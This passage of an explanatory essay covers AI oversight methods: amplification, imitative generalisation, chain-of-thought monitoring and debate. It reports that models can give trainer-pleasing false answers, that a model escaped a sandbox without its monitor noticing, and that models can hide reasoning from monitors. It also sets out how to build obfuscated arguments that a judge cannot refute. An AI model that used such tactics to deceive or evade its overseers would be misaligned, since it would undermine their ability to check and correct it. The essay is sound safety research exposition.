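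A physical simulation is harder. A program might predict what happens in a room by simulating every atom, including those of a person named Alice. To work out what the simulation implies about Alice's mood, HCH needs a "bridging" hypothesis that connects patterns of atoms with moods. It could search for one that fits what people already know about Alice. Christiano hoped this search would be no harder than finding the simulation.

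He was most worried about methods that work without resembling any human way of thinking. He described a program that forecasts the stock market by filling in a large table with numbers that satisfy certain constraints and maximise a mathematical quantity. There might be a good argument for the method, but it could be harder to find than the method itself, and a version people could understand could be much longer than the program. For other methods, past success might be the only reason to trust them. A careful reasoner can learn from that success that the final forecast is good, but has to do much more work to learn what the other entries in the table mean.

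In the stock-market case, there may be no argument to examine, which makes it a different problem from errors hidden in a long argument whose steps are written down.

### Answers that training cannot check

In 2020 Christiano asked which questions developers can train a model to answer truthfully. He called information accessible if developers can check it using other accessible information, or if a model trained on checkable questions would also answer questions about it correctly, and inaccessible otherwise. For example, what Alice will say next is accessible because one can wait and listen, but what she is thinking is probably inaccessible, even if a model predicts her words by representing her thoughts in detail.

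He wasn't sure about long-range forecasts. A model trained to predict tomorrow might also predict next year, if its method works over any period. One reader pointed out that this helps only if people have grounds to trust the extension to longer periods, since otherwise they can't tell whether it is correct.

Suppose developers nonetheless train a model to say whether Alice is happy. They can't check the answer, so they reward answers that are plausible and consistent with one another. Two policies do well under this training:

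- The model translates its own representation of Alice's state of mind into words.
- The model works out which answer its trainers will rate most highly, and gives that.

The second policy may be easier to learn. A model that predicts people well can already predict its trainers' reactions, but it would have to learn a new mechanism to describe a representation in words. The second policy also scores at least as well, because it gives the true answer whenever the trainers would reward it, and it scores better if the truth sometimes sounds wrong to them. Consistency checks make fabrication harder, but Christiano thought that a sufficiently capable model would pass them.

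The overseer's lack of information and the model's false answers have different causes. Even a sincere dermatologist can't say how she weighs what she sees, so the overseer would be just as unable to check the answers if every component were sincere. The false answers come from optimisation pressure, because the developers rewarded plausible answers where they couldn't reward true ones. Neither problem requires a model that wants to deceive anyone for its own purposes.

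An overseer could confine itself to accessible questions, but Christiano expected that to be a serious handicap. He compared it to a company that makes every decision by running tests on easily measured metrics. The company would let its code become unmaintainable and use up its customers' goodwill, since neither shows up in the metrics. An AI system with a simpler goal might not have this handicap, because a dangerous system needs only some long-term goal that happens to be accessible, while people who want human flourishing need access to that particular quantity.

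Christiano concluded that amplification and debate were unlikely to be complete solutions, because they would eventually encounter knowledge that no amplified system produces. He knew of no other approach that handled this problem better, and he still considered amplification the best concrete strategy to scale up. One reviewer expected any method of accessing such knowledge to reduce either performance or safety.

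### Imitative generalisation

Christiano proposed a fix in 2020 called "learning the prior", which later became better known as imitative generalisation. The idea is to find out what a person would believe if they had learned from all the data the model has seen.

Suppose a clinic has 20,000 photographs of moles with laboratory results, and its doctors usually laid a ruler beside the moles that worried them. A network trained end to end may learn to treat a ruler as a sign of cancer, and it will then fail at a clinic that doesn't use rulers. Imitative generalisation puts a written hypothesis, z, between the data and the answers.

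1. A search program proposes a z, which might be a set of notes on how to recognise a dangerous mole.
2. H judges how plausible z is before seeing the data. This gives the prior, P_H(z).
3. For each photograph x_i, H uses z to estimate how likely the actual laboratory result y_i was. This gives P_H(y_i | x_i, z).
4. The program looks for the z with the highest total score, log P_H(z) + Σ log P_H(y_i | x_i, z).
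5. H uses the winning z to judge photographs from the new clinic, and a model learns to imitate H's judgements.

If one set of notes lists ragged edges as a sign of cancer and another lists rulers as a sign of cancer everywhere, H will find the second set much less plausible. If H thinks the second set is a thousand times less likely, it will be chosen only if it fits the data more than a thousand times better. The notes could also truthfully record that doctors at this clinic put rulers beside suspicious moles. H would know not to rely on that elsewhere, so a person decides how lessons from the old data apply to new cases.

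H makes the predictions from z, so whatever improves them has to be in z. If a model were instead rewarded for accurate predictions and a convincing explanation, nothing would tie the explanation to how the model made its predictions.

The difficulty is the size of z. If the dermatologist's skill fitted on a few pages, she could have written them herself. A z that performs about as well as a trained network might be as long as an encyclopedia, or might not be ordinary prose, and H could judge it only with the help of amplification or debate. Helpers can look up the passages relevant to one photograph, which handles the third step. Judging the plausibility of the whole is harder, because two notes that are each believable may contradict each other. With 10,000 notes there are about 50 million pairs to compare, and some conflicts appear only among three or more notes. H might only need to judge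 whether a given change makes z more or less plausible, rather than score the whole, but nobody has shown that this is enough. A search for the highest score will also favour any z whose flaws H tends to miss.

The idea's developers described it as a research proposal with serious open questions, which they never resolved. Work on the underlying problem continued under the name "eliciting latent knowledge", which means getting a model to report what it knows when nobody can check the report.

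### After distillation

Even when helpers find an argument they can check, the trained model may not use it, because distillation teaches it only the final answers. As distillation improves, more of the reasoning moves out of subquestions that people can read and into a single model call that hides the steps.

The design of current models has so far limited how much reasoning fits into one call. A Transformer passes each word fragment through a fixed number of layers, so it can carry out only a limited number of dependent steps before it produces some output. For longer reasoning, it must write down intermediate results and read them back. An overseer can inspect this text, which is called the chain of thought. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) describes monitoring it as potentially far more effective than monitoring actions and outputs alone.

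A year later, models can do much more without writing out their reasoning. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), reports that several of the properties that make models monitorable are weakening. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) add in the accompanying technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, that some are weakening faster than they expected. AISI had models answer mathematics problems without writing out any working. According to a Chinese news report on the findings, 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控* (2026), GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, while the limit for models tested earlier was about six minutes.

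*Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* tried to measure the same ability on a wider range of tasks. Its researchers told the model to answer immediately, confirmed that it used no hidden reasoning, and compared its results with GPT-5.5's.

| Questions answered without written reasoning | GPT-5.5 | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Causal reasoning | 44% | 100% |
| Following a chain of look-ups | 63% | 100% |
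| Graduate-level science | 64% | 89% |
| Competition mathematics | 39% | 77% |
| Abstract visual puzzles (ARC-AGI-2) | 1% | 55% |
| Sudoku | 25% | 31% |
| KenKen, an arithmetic puzzle | 3% | 15% |

The researchers also estimated each model's time horizon, which is how long a person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. They put it at three minutes for GPT-5.5 and probably between 15 and 40 minutes for GPT-6 Astra, but the second estimate depends heavily on an assumption. GPT-6 Astra scored at least 98 per cent on ten of the 37 sets of tasks, and a curve fitted to the short-answer results gave 150 minutes. The researchers then added ten imaginary sets of tasks lasting between two and 96 hours, assumed that the model would fail all of them, and got 19 minutes. When a reader asked what justified the assumption, they replied that the original curve was hardly informative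 either, because so many scores were at or near the maximum. The table doesn't depend on the curve, and it shows a large improvement on most kinds of question, though not on sudoku or KenKen.

A 50 per cent success rate is too low for an overseer who needs reliable answers. The model's time horizon for 80 per cent success was only about a minute and a half with the imaginary tasks included.

A reader may have little evidence of how a model reached its answer. In one small experiment, researchers appended the numbers from 1 to 500 to each mathematics question, and accuracy without written reasoning rose from 77 to about 90 per cent. The numbers contain no information about the problem, so they presumably help by giving the model more places to carry out computation before it answers.

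Models are also getting better at controlling their written reasoning. AISI asked models to leave specified content out of it. According to 凤凰网科技, recent models did this better than earlier ones, but rarely kept it up over tens of thousands of words. Because the models were instructed to omit the content, the result doesn't show how often they omit things unprompted. In another test, AISI told models to escape from a simulated sandbox, an environment that restricts what a program can reach, while a monitor watched their actions but not their reasoning. In the weakest sandbox, 45 per cent of the attempts by a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 succeeded without raising an alarm, compared with less than 15 per cent for earlier models. The model refused to try in 64 per cent of runs, so it escaped unnoticed in about 16 per cent of all runs. The monitor caught nearly all the attempts that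 required the most complicated actions.

### Why ordinary progress makes this worse

OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (Wang et al., 2026) examined how pretraining, architecture, reinforcement learning and training on model-generated text affect a model's ability to solve problems without written reasoning and its ability to control what its written reasoning contains. The first ability improved with some changes in architecture and with lower perplexity, a measure of how uncertain a model is about the next word fragment. Reinforcement learning and model-generated training data could increase the second. The researchers call both abilities imperfect proxies for how well a monitor can catch misbehaviour, but they expect written reasoning to become harder to monitor as models become more intelligent.

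Pretraining aims to lower perplexity, and a model that predicts text better will tend to do more reasoning inside a single call, even if nobody intends this and the model is not concealing anything. The Stack quotes OpenAI's model card as reporting a "substantial decrease" in the monitorability of GPT-6 Astra's reasoning. It also quotes Tomek Korbak of OpenAI, who wrote that monitoring this reasoning has "no good substitute now".

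The capability that matters for amplification is how much a model can work out internally in one call, compared with how much a helper can check. Ought's thought experiment gave each helper 15 minutes. If the model can do 40 minutes' worth of mathematics in one call without writing anything down, its answer to a single leaf question may depend on more reasoning than a helper could reconstruct in 15 minutes. Splitting the question further doesn't fix this, because the model can still answer the larger question directly, and people may not be able to find smaller questions that lead to the same answer. With learned judgement, the problem appears at a much lower level of capability. For example, a classifier can outperform a checklist at recognising moles without a long chain of reasoning.

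An overseer can keep each answer checkable by giving the leaf questions to a weaker model, or by accepting only answers whose written steps are enough for another copy of the model to reach the same conclusion. Either rule would exclude an answer like the dermatologist's, even when it is right.

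## Long arguments whose flaw nobody can find

The dermatologist's judgement gives an overseer no steps to check. An argument can also fail when every step is in plain language and a person could check any one of them. If it has thousands of steps and one is false, the conclusion may be wrong without anybody knowing where the mistake is. Researchers call this an obfuscated argument. They encountered it in experiments on debate, where two models argue before a human judge, but it affects amplification too.

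### Testing debate with people

In late 2019, a team at OpenAI used people to test whether debate favours the truth. Two people who knew physics well stood in for the models, as Barnes, Christiano and colleagues describe in *Writeup*. One defended the right answer to a problem and the other a wrong answer, and a judge who knew less physics had to decide between them. The problems came from *Thinking Physics*, a book of puzzles that require little mathematics but a good grasp of the concepts. In one, the reader must work out what happens to the water level when a floating ice cube with a large air bubble in it melts. The team wanted judges to be right more than 90 per cent of the time after reading a debate for at most ten minutes.

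Free-form debates did not work reliably, even with smart, motivated judges who spent about an hour on them. Dishonest debaters dodged questions, pretended not to understand them and steered attention away from the weak parts of their case. The team therefore split the debates into rounds. Each side made a few claims, one disputed claim became the subject of the next round, and the judge decided only the last and narrowest dispute.

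Dishonest debaters then exploited ambiguous words. For example, "the iceberg" could mean the ice alone or the ice with its air bubble, depending on which part of the argument was under attack. The team responded by adding cross-examination, in which a debater questions a copy of the opponent saved at the moment it made a claim. The copy has no access to the later debate, so it can't choose whichever meaning has since become convenient. Since human debaters can't be copied, a teammate who has seen only the earlier part of the debate can play the same role.

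These changes dealt with evasion and ambiguity, but Barnes and Christiano reported in *Debate update* in December 2020 that a dishonest debater could still often build an argument with a fatal error that was very hard to locate. As far as they could tell, this was possible for every physics question they had been studying, and they had no fix.

Barnes's team did not publish a success rate, and had not systematically tested whether other experts could find the errors in the arguments. Barnes told Filan (2021) in an interview that the team had not "robustly experimentally shown" that the tactic works. They had constructed a number of such arguments and judged by eye that a practised debater could produce them in general. She was still pessimistic, and thought the problem made debate significantly less powerful than the team had hoped.

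### A number whose factors nobody can name

Barnes and Christiano illustrate the problem with RSA-2048, a 617-digit number published as a factoring challenge. It is the product of two large primes, but nobody has published them. The debate is about whether the number has any prime factors other than itself.

The honest debater runs a primality test, a quick procedure that can show a number is not prime without finding its factors. The debater then gives a proof that the test is reliable, made up of two claims: a certain lemma is true, and it implies that the test never mistakes a prime for a composite number.

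The dishonest debater picks a number M and also makes two claims. The example works best if both concern the smaller factor, which must lie below the square root of RSA-2048:

1. There is no prime factor below M.
2. There is no prime factor from M up to the square root.

If both claims were true, RSA-2048 would be prime. The honest debater knows that one claim is false, but not which one. Someone who could always tell would know whether the smaller factor was below or above any chosen M. They could then find the factor by repeatedly halving the range, which would take about a thousand answers.

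So the honest debater can only say that one of the two claims must be wrong, and the dishonest debater can say the same about the proof of the primality test. If the judge asks for more detail, both arguments keep expanding into smaller steps. In both, one side says a step is true while the other thinks it has a small chance of being false.

Barnes and Christiano did not think this example would defeat a debate. The two arguments look very different, and the honest debater might persuade the judge that checking the proof is much easier than factoring the number. The judge could then treat the dishonest side's failure to find a mistake in the proof as good evidence that there isn't one, and give very little weight to the honest side's failure to find a factor. They worried about cases where the judge has no such clue, and pointed out that mathematicians have sometimes believed incorrect proofs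 for years.

### Two pipes and three icebergs

Barnes met an early case when she played both sides of a debate about which of two pipes would squirt water further. She was confident that without friction or other energy losses they must squirt equally far, because otherwise somebody could build a perpetual motion machine. But the dishonest side could appeal to Bernoulli's principle, under which a fluid at constant height has lower pressure where it flows faster. This suggested that one pipe had higher pressure than the other, and so would squirt water further. Barnes was pretty sure the argument was wrong but couldn't find the flaw.

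A judge might still prefer the perpetual motion argument because it is simpler. But the judge would then be weighing one whole argument against another, which debate is supposed to make unnecessary. A judge who doesn't understand the subject is more likely to settle one small claim correctly than to choose correctly between two whole arguments.

Honest arguments can also be long. In *Debate update*, Barnes and Christiano compared trees of claims for both sides of several physics problems. Nothing in the early branches of the dishonest trees showed which half contained the mistake, and the only apparent way to find it was to check every claim. The honest trees already had around 30 claims each when less than half finished. At the ends of the branches, the two sides' probabilities for a claim were at most about as far apart as 100 and 96 per cent. The judge often had to be at least 99 per cent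 sure of a claim to favour the honest side, which was probably too much to expect.

In a debate over a puzzle about three icebergs, the honest side's argument tree had more than 20 claims before even two of its branches reached something a judge could settle. The honest side would probably have lost if the debate had gone to one particular claim, because it had not planned which Wikipedia passages could support that claim. It would have had to rebuild that part of the argument around gravity and the iceberg's buoyancy in both water and air.

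Even a careful judge can have good reason to doubt a sound argument. If the conclusion depends on 30 independent steps and the judge is 99 per cent sure of each, the probability that they all hold is only 74 per cent. It falls to 29 per cent if the judge is 96 per cent sure of each.

### How to build one

The dishonest debater doesn't need to know where the error is. In the method Barnes and Christiano describe, the debater starts with the answer to be defended and looks for a related sub-claim that is probably true if the answer is right and about 50 per cent likely to be true if the answer is wrong. The sub-claim has to sound like something an honest debater would say and be substantial enough to support the answer if the judge accepts it.

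Suppose the dishonest side has to defend the false claim that the transit design without an interchange will carry more passengers. It might split this claim into two statements: that passengers care more about short waits than about easy changes between lines, and that if they do, this design will carry more passengers. At least one of these statements must be false. But if nobody has good evidence about what passengers prefer, the honest side can't tell which one to attack. The dishonest side can then split each statement again in the same way.

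After many rounds, the dishonest side will either be defending something true or have collected useful false claims that nobody has refuted, which it can then use to support the answer.

Formal logic makes the pattern exact. Let F be the false claim, and let A be an unrelated statement that is 50 per cent likely to be true. The dishonest side asserts "A" and "if A, then F". If A is true, the second assertion is false, and if A is false, the first one is. To defend them, it picks two more such statements, B and C, and makes four claims:

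- (1.1) B implies A.
- (1.2) If B implies A, then A.
- (2.1) C implies that A implies F.
- (2.2) If C implies that A implies F, then A implies F.

Exactly one of the four is false, and which one depends on facts that neither side knows:

| A | B | C | False claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| False | True | Either | 1.1 |
| False | False | Either | 1.2 |
| True | Either | True | 2.1 |
| True | Either | False | 2.2 |

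Each claim is false with probability one quarter. After ten rounds of splitting there are 1,024 claims, and still only one is false. An honest debater who has to guess which branch to follow will reach the false claim about once in a thousand debates.

The error can also start as a wrong number. Suppose both debaters know that a long list contains 5,000 items of some kind, but they can count exactly only over short stretches and must estimate the rest. The dishonest debater claims that there are 5,008, and raises the estimate for each half of the list by about four to match. Further splits spread the excess more thinly, until it is much smaller than the normal error of an estimate. After ten splits there are 1,024 stretches, and about eight contain a mistake. An honest debater who guesses at every split will reach one of those eight less than 1 per cent of the time.

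### Why the judge cannot tell the difference

Suppose a judge sees an argument with 1,000 steps, all of which must be true for the conclusion to follow. One side says the argument is sound, and the other says it contains an error but can't say where. The judge checks 100 steps at random and finds nothing wrong. This will always happen if the argument is sound, but it will also happen 90 per cent of the time if one step is false.

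A judge who always sides with whoever is defending the argument lets dishonest debaters win with obfuscated arguments, and one who always sides with whoever alleges an error lets them defeat any long argument with a vague accusation. Checking all 1,000 steps would settle the matter, but if there were time for that, the debate would be unnecessary. Both sides could write out their full arguments, and a model trained to imitate human judgement could check every line.

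Barnes and Christiano considered other ways to recognize a dishonest argument. Such an argument usually isn't the debater's reason for believing the conclusion, since the debater doesn't believe it. But honest debaters often can't give their real reasons either, because an expert may rely on intuition and shortcuts that have to be justified or replaced with a longer argument before a layperson can check them. Long arguments in which every step has to hold are also suspicious, but the honest trees for the iceberg problems had that form too.

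One reader suggested that the honest side could start a second debate about whether the first argument was obfuscated. The researchers agreed that this was the obvious next step, but they worried that an expert might only be able to say that this approach to the problem feels messy, based on experience solving many others. Such knowledge is hard to defend step by step, for the same reasons as the dermatologist's.

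A more hopeful reader noted that an obfuscated argument has to spread its error over many branches, so that none looks much more doubtful than the rest. That is easy when the question is where a prime factor lies, but it may be difficult in other subjects, and people may be able to recognise when it is. If so, judges could trust long arguments in those subjects, though nobody has yet identified the subjects.

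### Why amplification has the same weakness

Amplification has no opposing debaters, but like debate, it relies on being able to trust a large tree after looking at only part of it. In reply to a reader's question about the connection, the researchers explained that the equivalent of an obfuscated argument is a decomposition containing questions the model doesn't know how to answer. Without unpacking the whole tree, an overseer can't always tell whether the tree uses such a decomposition and gives a wrong answer, or uses a good one and gives a right answer.

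Suppose H wants to know whether a number is prime, and the number is actually composite. H divides the possible range of its smallest factor into 1,000 intervals that are equally likely to contain it, and asks a different copy of X about each one. None of the copies can find a factor, so each gives the more likely answer, that its interval doesn't contain one. That answer is right for 999 of the intervals, but H wrongly concludes from the full set that the number is prime.

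The copies could instead report probabilities, each assigning its interval a 0.1 per cent chance of containing the factor. If H treats the intervals as independent, the chance that none contains a factor is 37 per cent, even though a quick test may have shown that the number is composite. The 2020 debate rules address this by making each answer conditional on the earlier ones. If the first 999 intervals contain no factor, a copy with that test result should give the last one a probability of 100 per cent. This prevents the contradiction, but it doesn't help anybody find the factor.

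*Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* describes in general terms how much work this adds. Suppose a model solves a problem in 1,000 steps that are too difficult for a person to judge, and each can be expanded into 1,000 simpler steps that a person can judge. The full argument has a million steps. Debate should need only about 2,000, because one side writes out the first 1,000, the other points to a wrong one, and the first side expands only that one. But if the second side doesn't know which step is wrong, it has to ask for every step to be expanded, which again takes a million steps.

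Early theoretical results were much stronger, showing that a judge with limited computing power could get correct answers to some problems whose full solutions would be exponentially long. The original debate protocol covered PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory but possibly an enormous amount of time. Cross-examination extended this to NEXP, a class that includes problems whose proofs may be exponentially long. But both results assumed debaters with unlimited computing power, who could always find a flaw if there was one.

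Barnes and Christiano concluded that with realistic debaters the guarantee covers only a class of problems called MA, which have proofs of manageable length that a judge can check quickly with the help of some random choices. People can therefore trust a conclusion only if the debaters could have verified it with their own computing power. Debate may still handle arguments too long for an unaided person, provided they are not too long for the models.

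Later protocols try to relax this limit by excluding arguments that a few errors could overturn. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a claim that needs the support of a majority of 99 papers and has exactly 50, so an opponent would have to check all 50. The exclusion also applies to true arguments, because the protocol in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) "cannot distinguish between true and false arguments" of this sort.

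### Experiments with language models

Researchers still take the problem seriously. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025) outlines how a developer might argue that a model trained through debate is safe. Part of the case is that the model gives nearly the same answers as a full examination of the arguments would. The sketch identifies obfuscated arguments as the main way this could fail. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) describes changing debate to avoid obfuscated arguments as "an area of active research".

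Experiments with language models have so far provided only indirect evidence about how often obfuscation happens in practice. In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) trained models on a protocol designed to prevent it. One copy of Llama-3.2-1B split claims about a long passage into parts, and another estimated how likely each part was to be true. Larger models checked the final claims. Instead of learning to reason truthfully, the trained models exploited weaknesses in the estimates or settled into exchanges that conveyed no information. Guan and Hou argue that the models' small size is not the only reason, because training can fail to find an honest strategy even when it is the best one in theory. But a model with a billion parameters is a poor test of sophisticated arguments, and even before training, the estimator sometimes failed to give a valid probability. The questions were also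 about passages that a person could read, so the protocol could fail even if no flaw was too hard to find.

Results from mathematics are more encouraging. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* compared debate with training a single model directly on a judge model's scores. Under direct training, the scores kept rising while the share of correct answers soon peaked and then fell. Debate could reduce this problem. This result is good evidence that an opponent can expose some of the false answers that a judge would otherwise reward. But if a solution is short enough to read in full, the opponent can check it line by line for the mistake, and an obfuscated argument makes that kind of search impractical.

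In another group's training runs on competition mathematics, a critic model learned to attack nearly every solution in harsh language, and the judge increasingly rejected correct ones. In some runs the critic first agreed that a solution looked right, then called it incorrect in its final turn, when the other side could no longer reply. This is a crude way of claiming that a sound argument contains an error without showing where. The tactic worked faster on a weak judge than on a stronger one, and the proposed solutions kept improving despite the false accusations. These results show that training can produce this tactic, but the published comparison used only one random seed, so it can't establish how often that happens.

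*When does debate help a weak judge?* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) compared debate with consultancy, where a single model argues for its answer unopposed. On coding, logic and mathematics tasks, debate did better only when the judge was capable enough. When debate failed, the cause may have been the judge's limited ability, even if the honest side had found and explained the flaw.

A direct test would have to separate these possibilities. Researchers could take questions that a model answers correctly, train a copy to defend wrong answers, and then ask the original model to find the false step in each argument. If it often judged the conclusion wrong but found the false step no more often than it would by guessing, the arguments would be obfuscated. Giving it more time would show how much extra work it takes to find the flaw.

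### Mistakes, training and intent

A sincere reasoner can produce such an argument by accident. The mathematicians behind the incorrect proofs had no need to deceive anyone, and the copies of X in the prime-number example all gave their best answers. If every component were sincere, none would obfuscate deliberately, and each could openly say which questions it couldn't answer. But honest mistakes would remain an ordinary limitation, because the overseer would have no practical way to rule them out in a very long argument.

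Optimisation pressure makes bad arguments more common. If training rewards a debater for winning, it will reinforce ways of splitting a question that keep the opponent from locating the flaw. This can happen without the debater intending it or knowing that its answer is wrong, as long as it tries many decompositions and is rewarded for the ones that win. In amplification, training that rewards convincing trees of subquestions and answers could have the same effect. An adversarial component could also use the method deliberately, and save it for the questions where a wrong answer helps it most.

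The dishonest side does not need to be more capable, because constructing a long argument takes much less work than finding its one false step. Barnes had exactly the same knowledge on both sides of the debate about the pipes, and the people who built the other dishonest trees faced opponents of similar ability. If both debaters become more capable, the honest side can search longer arguments, but the dishonest side can also write longer ones.

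The problem can arise as soon as a model can reach conclusions by a shortcut but the full argument is too long for it to check. The physics debaters of 2020 were already in this position with puzzles from a popular book. More capable models will be able to check the full arguments for those puzzles, but people will want to use these models for questions with much longer arguments.

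## When checking a random part of a decomposition is enough

A judge who reads a random sample of an obfuscated argument will probably miss its one false step. Other arguments lead to a false conclusion only if many of their steps are false. When the conclusion of such an argument is false, a fairly small random sample will almost certainly contain a false step, even if neither debater knows where the false steps are. Between 2024 and 2026, complexity theorists used this difference to prove theorems about how much an overseer has to check.

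### Human judgement as an oracle

The theorems treat human judgement as an oracle, a computer science term for a black box that answers questions but whose workings nobody can inspect. Given a question u, the oracle returns O(u), which is 1 for yes and 0 for no. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* gives the example of a researcher who wants to know whether caffeine helps college students learn. The researcher plans to collect the published studies, drop any with clear methodological flaws, keep the randomised trials that measured final exam results after at least six weeks, and combine them statistically. A program can do the statistics, but deciding whether a flaw is clear takes judgement, so each such decision is a question for the oracle.

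A language model can carry out this plan by predicting how an expert would answer each question, but somebody has to check the predictions. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2024) gives a method that takes very little of the expert's time. One model writes out every step, including its predictions. The other flags one step as wrong, and the expert judges only that step. An honest model has to do only slightly more work than the plan itself requires, however much computing power its opponent uses.

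The first model has to write out its whole argument in steps that a person can judge, and this argument may be far longer than the reasoning the model used. Some translation should exist, because human judgement and the model's reasoning are both computations, and computer scientists widely assume that one kind of computer can imitate another using at most some power of the original number of steps. But that power could be large. If it were 100, a two-step shortcut would become an argument with about 10^30 steps. More realistically, a model may have learned a quick rule of thumb from its training data, and a person might have to go through much of that data to see why the rule works.

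Later protocols therefore arrange the argument as a tree and explore only part of it. Each question splits into q subquestions, and the tree is d levels deep. It has q^d leaves, and a person can judge each one with one query to the oracle. An aggregator, a simple rule that everybody agrees on in advance, turns the q subanswers into an answer to the question above. If all the subanswers are correct, its result must be correct too.

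If the aggregator refuses a proposed split, the debater who proposed it loses, so honest debaters have to use splits that are obviously valid. But the theorems give no protection if the aggregator accepts a split with a gap, such as the missing question about the interchange in the transit example.

Papers on these protocols usually call the model that defends an answer Alice and the model that challenges it Bob. One early idea for dealing with obfuscation was to let Bob test Alice. Suppose Alice claims that none of 1,000 intervals contains a factor of a huge number. Bob multiplies two primes he has chosen and asks a fresh copy of Alice about the product. He knows the factors, so he can expose a false answer, and if she says she doesn't know, she has admitted that she can't answer questions of this type. But Bob needs test questions that he knows the answers to and that Alice can't tell apart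 from real ones. For some problems, such as Bitcoin's proof-of-work puzzles, producing a puzzle together with its solution is itself hard. The researchers did not find a general version of the test, and turned to a protocol that lets Bob be uncertain.

### Prover-estimator debate

Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras published this protocol in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025). Alice, the prover, has to defend an answer, while Bob, the estimator, only has to say how likely her claims are to be true.

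1. Alice states her answer, and Bob gives a probability for the claim under debate.
2. Alice says whether Bob's probability is too high, too low or about right, and splits the claim into subclaims.
3. Bob gives a probability for every combination of true and false subclaims. A random draw picks one combination according to these probabilities, and the aggregator turns it into a verdict on the claim.
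4. Alice scores the difference between the verdict and Bob's earlier probability. If Bob had said 20 per cent and she called that too low, she gains 0.8 when the verdict is "true" and loses 0.2 when it is "false". Bob's score is the opposite of hers.
5. Alice chooses a subclaim that she thinks Bob has misjudged, and the debate continues with it. At the bottom, a person's judgement replaces the random draw.

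Suppose Alice splits a false claim into 99 subclaims that must all hold. Exactly one is false, and neither debater knows which. Bob says that one is false and that each is equally likely to be the one. Every combination in his distribution makes the main claim false, which agrees with his earlier estimate. Whichever subclaim Alice chooses is almost certainly true, and Bob has given it a probability of 98/99. She can gain only about 0.01 from the difference, so Bob avoids defeat without finding the false subclaim.

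The general theorem has one part for each side. For any strategy that Alice adopts, there is a Bob who needs only moderately more computing power than she does, and whose estimates she can't on average distinguish from the truth. If she answers correctly with probability p, her expected score against him is at most

p / ρ^(d+1) + η,

where η is an error that Bob can shrink by using more computing power. An honest Alice who knows the answers to all the subclaims can be sure of an expected score of at least 1/ρ^(d+1), so in the end it pays her to be right. The stakes rise by a factor of ρ each round, which lets her recover earlier losses once Bob's estimates stop being consistent.

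The guarantee for an honest Alice requires a stable argument. An argument is ρ-stable if changing each subanswer with probability at most ε can change the combined answer with probability at most ρε. To see why this is needed, suppose all 99 subclaims are true, but a dishonest Bob says that exactly one is false and that each is equally likely to be the one. On his account the main claim is false, yet each of his separate estimates is off by only about 1 percentage point. He said the same thing in the obfuscated case, when he was honest, so the scores can't distinguish the two cases and the protocol rejects both arguments.

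The original proof defined stability incorrectly, using the probability of each subclaim given the others. A revision in July 2026 uses the probability of each subclaim on its own. Three new co-authors, Lijie Chen, Jiawei Li and Zhiyang Xun, found and fixed the error.

The theorem also does not yet provide a training method. The computation Bob needs includes a factor of 2^(3q), which is about 33,000 for five subclaims and 10^89 for 99, so Alice can use only a few subclaims at a time. The proof constructs Bob using the true answers, so it shows that a suitable Bob exists, but not that training would find him. The guarantee holds on average over many questions, and it assumes that Alice's strategy stays fixed while Bob responds to it. The paper suggests updating Bob several times for every update to Alice so that he can keep up.

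### Whether this solves obfuscation

When Brown-Cohen and Irving (2025) announced the protocol in *Prover-Estimator Debate*, they emphasised that it needs stability to be useful but not to be safe. An unstable argument stops an honest Alice from winning, but doesn't let a dishonest one win. Beth Barnes, who had led the human debates in which obfuscation first came up, was impressed by the mathematics but thought it should not much change anyone's view of whether obfuscated arguments are a problem for recursive decomposition.

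Jacob Pfau, who also works on debate, asked why not. He distinguished soundness (the judge doesn't accept false claims) from completeness (an honest debater can get true claims accepted). If obfuscation now threatens only completeness, he argued, most people who knew about the problem should see this as significant progress. Barnes replied that she had always considered it a completeness problem, because a judge can get soundness by ignoring every argument that might be obfuscated. The hard part, she said, is picking out the honest arguments among them, and she did not think the new protocol solved the original examples.

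The protocol lets a judge accept a stable argument after seeing only a small part of it and gives Alice a reason to look for one, so it does more than ignore suspicious arguments. But an overseer with an honest argument that can't be made stable is no better off than before. Barnes hoped for a protocol that could recognise when the debaters would know which branch contained a flaw if there were one. A mathematician can often tell quickly whether a proposed lemma is right, while nobody can tell which interval contains a prime factor. Stability doesn't distinguish these cases, because a proof and a list of intervals said to contain no prime factor both fail if one part is false. Barnes also thought the honest side in the experiments she and Christiano described might have done better with more independent lines of evidence.

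### Measuring how easily an argument breaks

In October 2026, Li and colleagues replaced the estimates and scores with a simpler protocol. It handles the same class of problems, but its guarantee holds for every individual question. The protocol uses fractional block sensitivity, written ρ because it equals the stability number above.

Take the subanswers that Alice has claimed. A sensitive block is a set of subanswers that would change the combined answer if all of them were flipped. Now give each subanswer i a weight t_i of zero or more, so that the weights in every sensitive block B add up to at least 1. The fractional block sensitivity is the smallest total weight that makes this possible:

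ρ = min Σ t_i, such that Σ_{i in B} t_i ≥ 1 for every sensitive block B.

Suppose a claim counts as true if most of the published papers on the subject are sound and support it. Alice lists two thirds of the papers as doing so. If the claim is false, she must have wrongly listed at least a sixth of all the papers, or a quarter of her list. Spreading the weight evenly over her list gives ρ = 4.

If the claim instead requires all n parts to hold, each part is a sensitive block by itself. Each part then needs a weight of 1, so ρ = n.

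For a majority, ρ depends heavily on the margin. Suppose Alice says that m of 99 papers support a claim, where m is a majority. If a majority don't actually support it, she must be wrong about at least m − 49 of those m papers, so ρ = m/(m − 49).

| Papers that Alice counts as support | Fewest that must be wrong if the claim is false | ρ | ρ³ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1 | 50 | 125,000 |
| 55 | 6 | 9.2 | 770 |
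| 60 | 11 | 5.5 | 162 |
| 66 | 17 | 3.9 | 59 |
| 99 | 50 | 2.0 | 8 |

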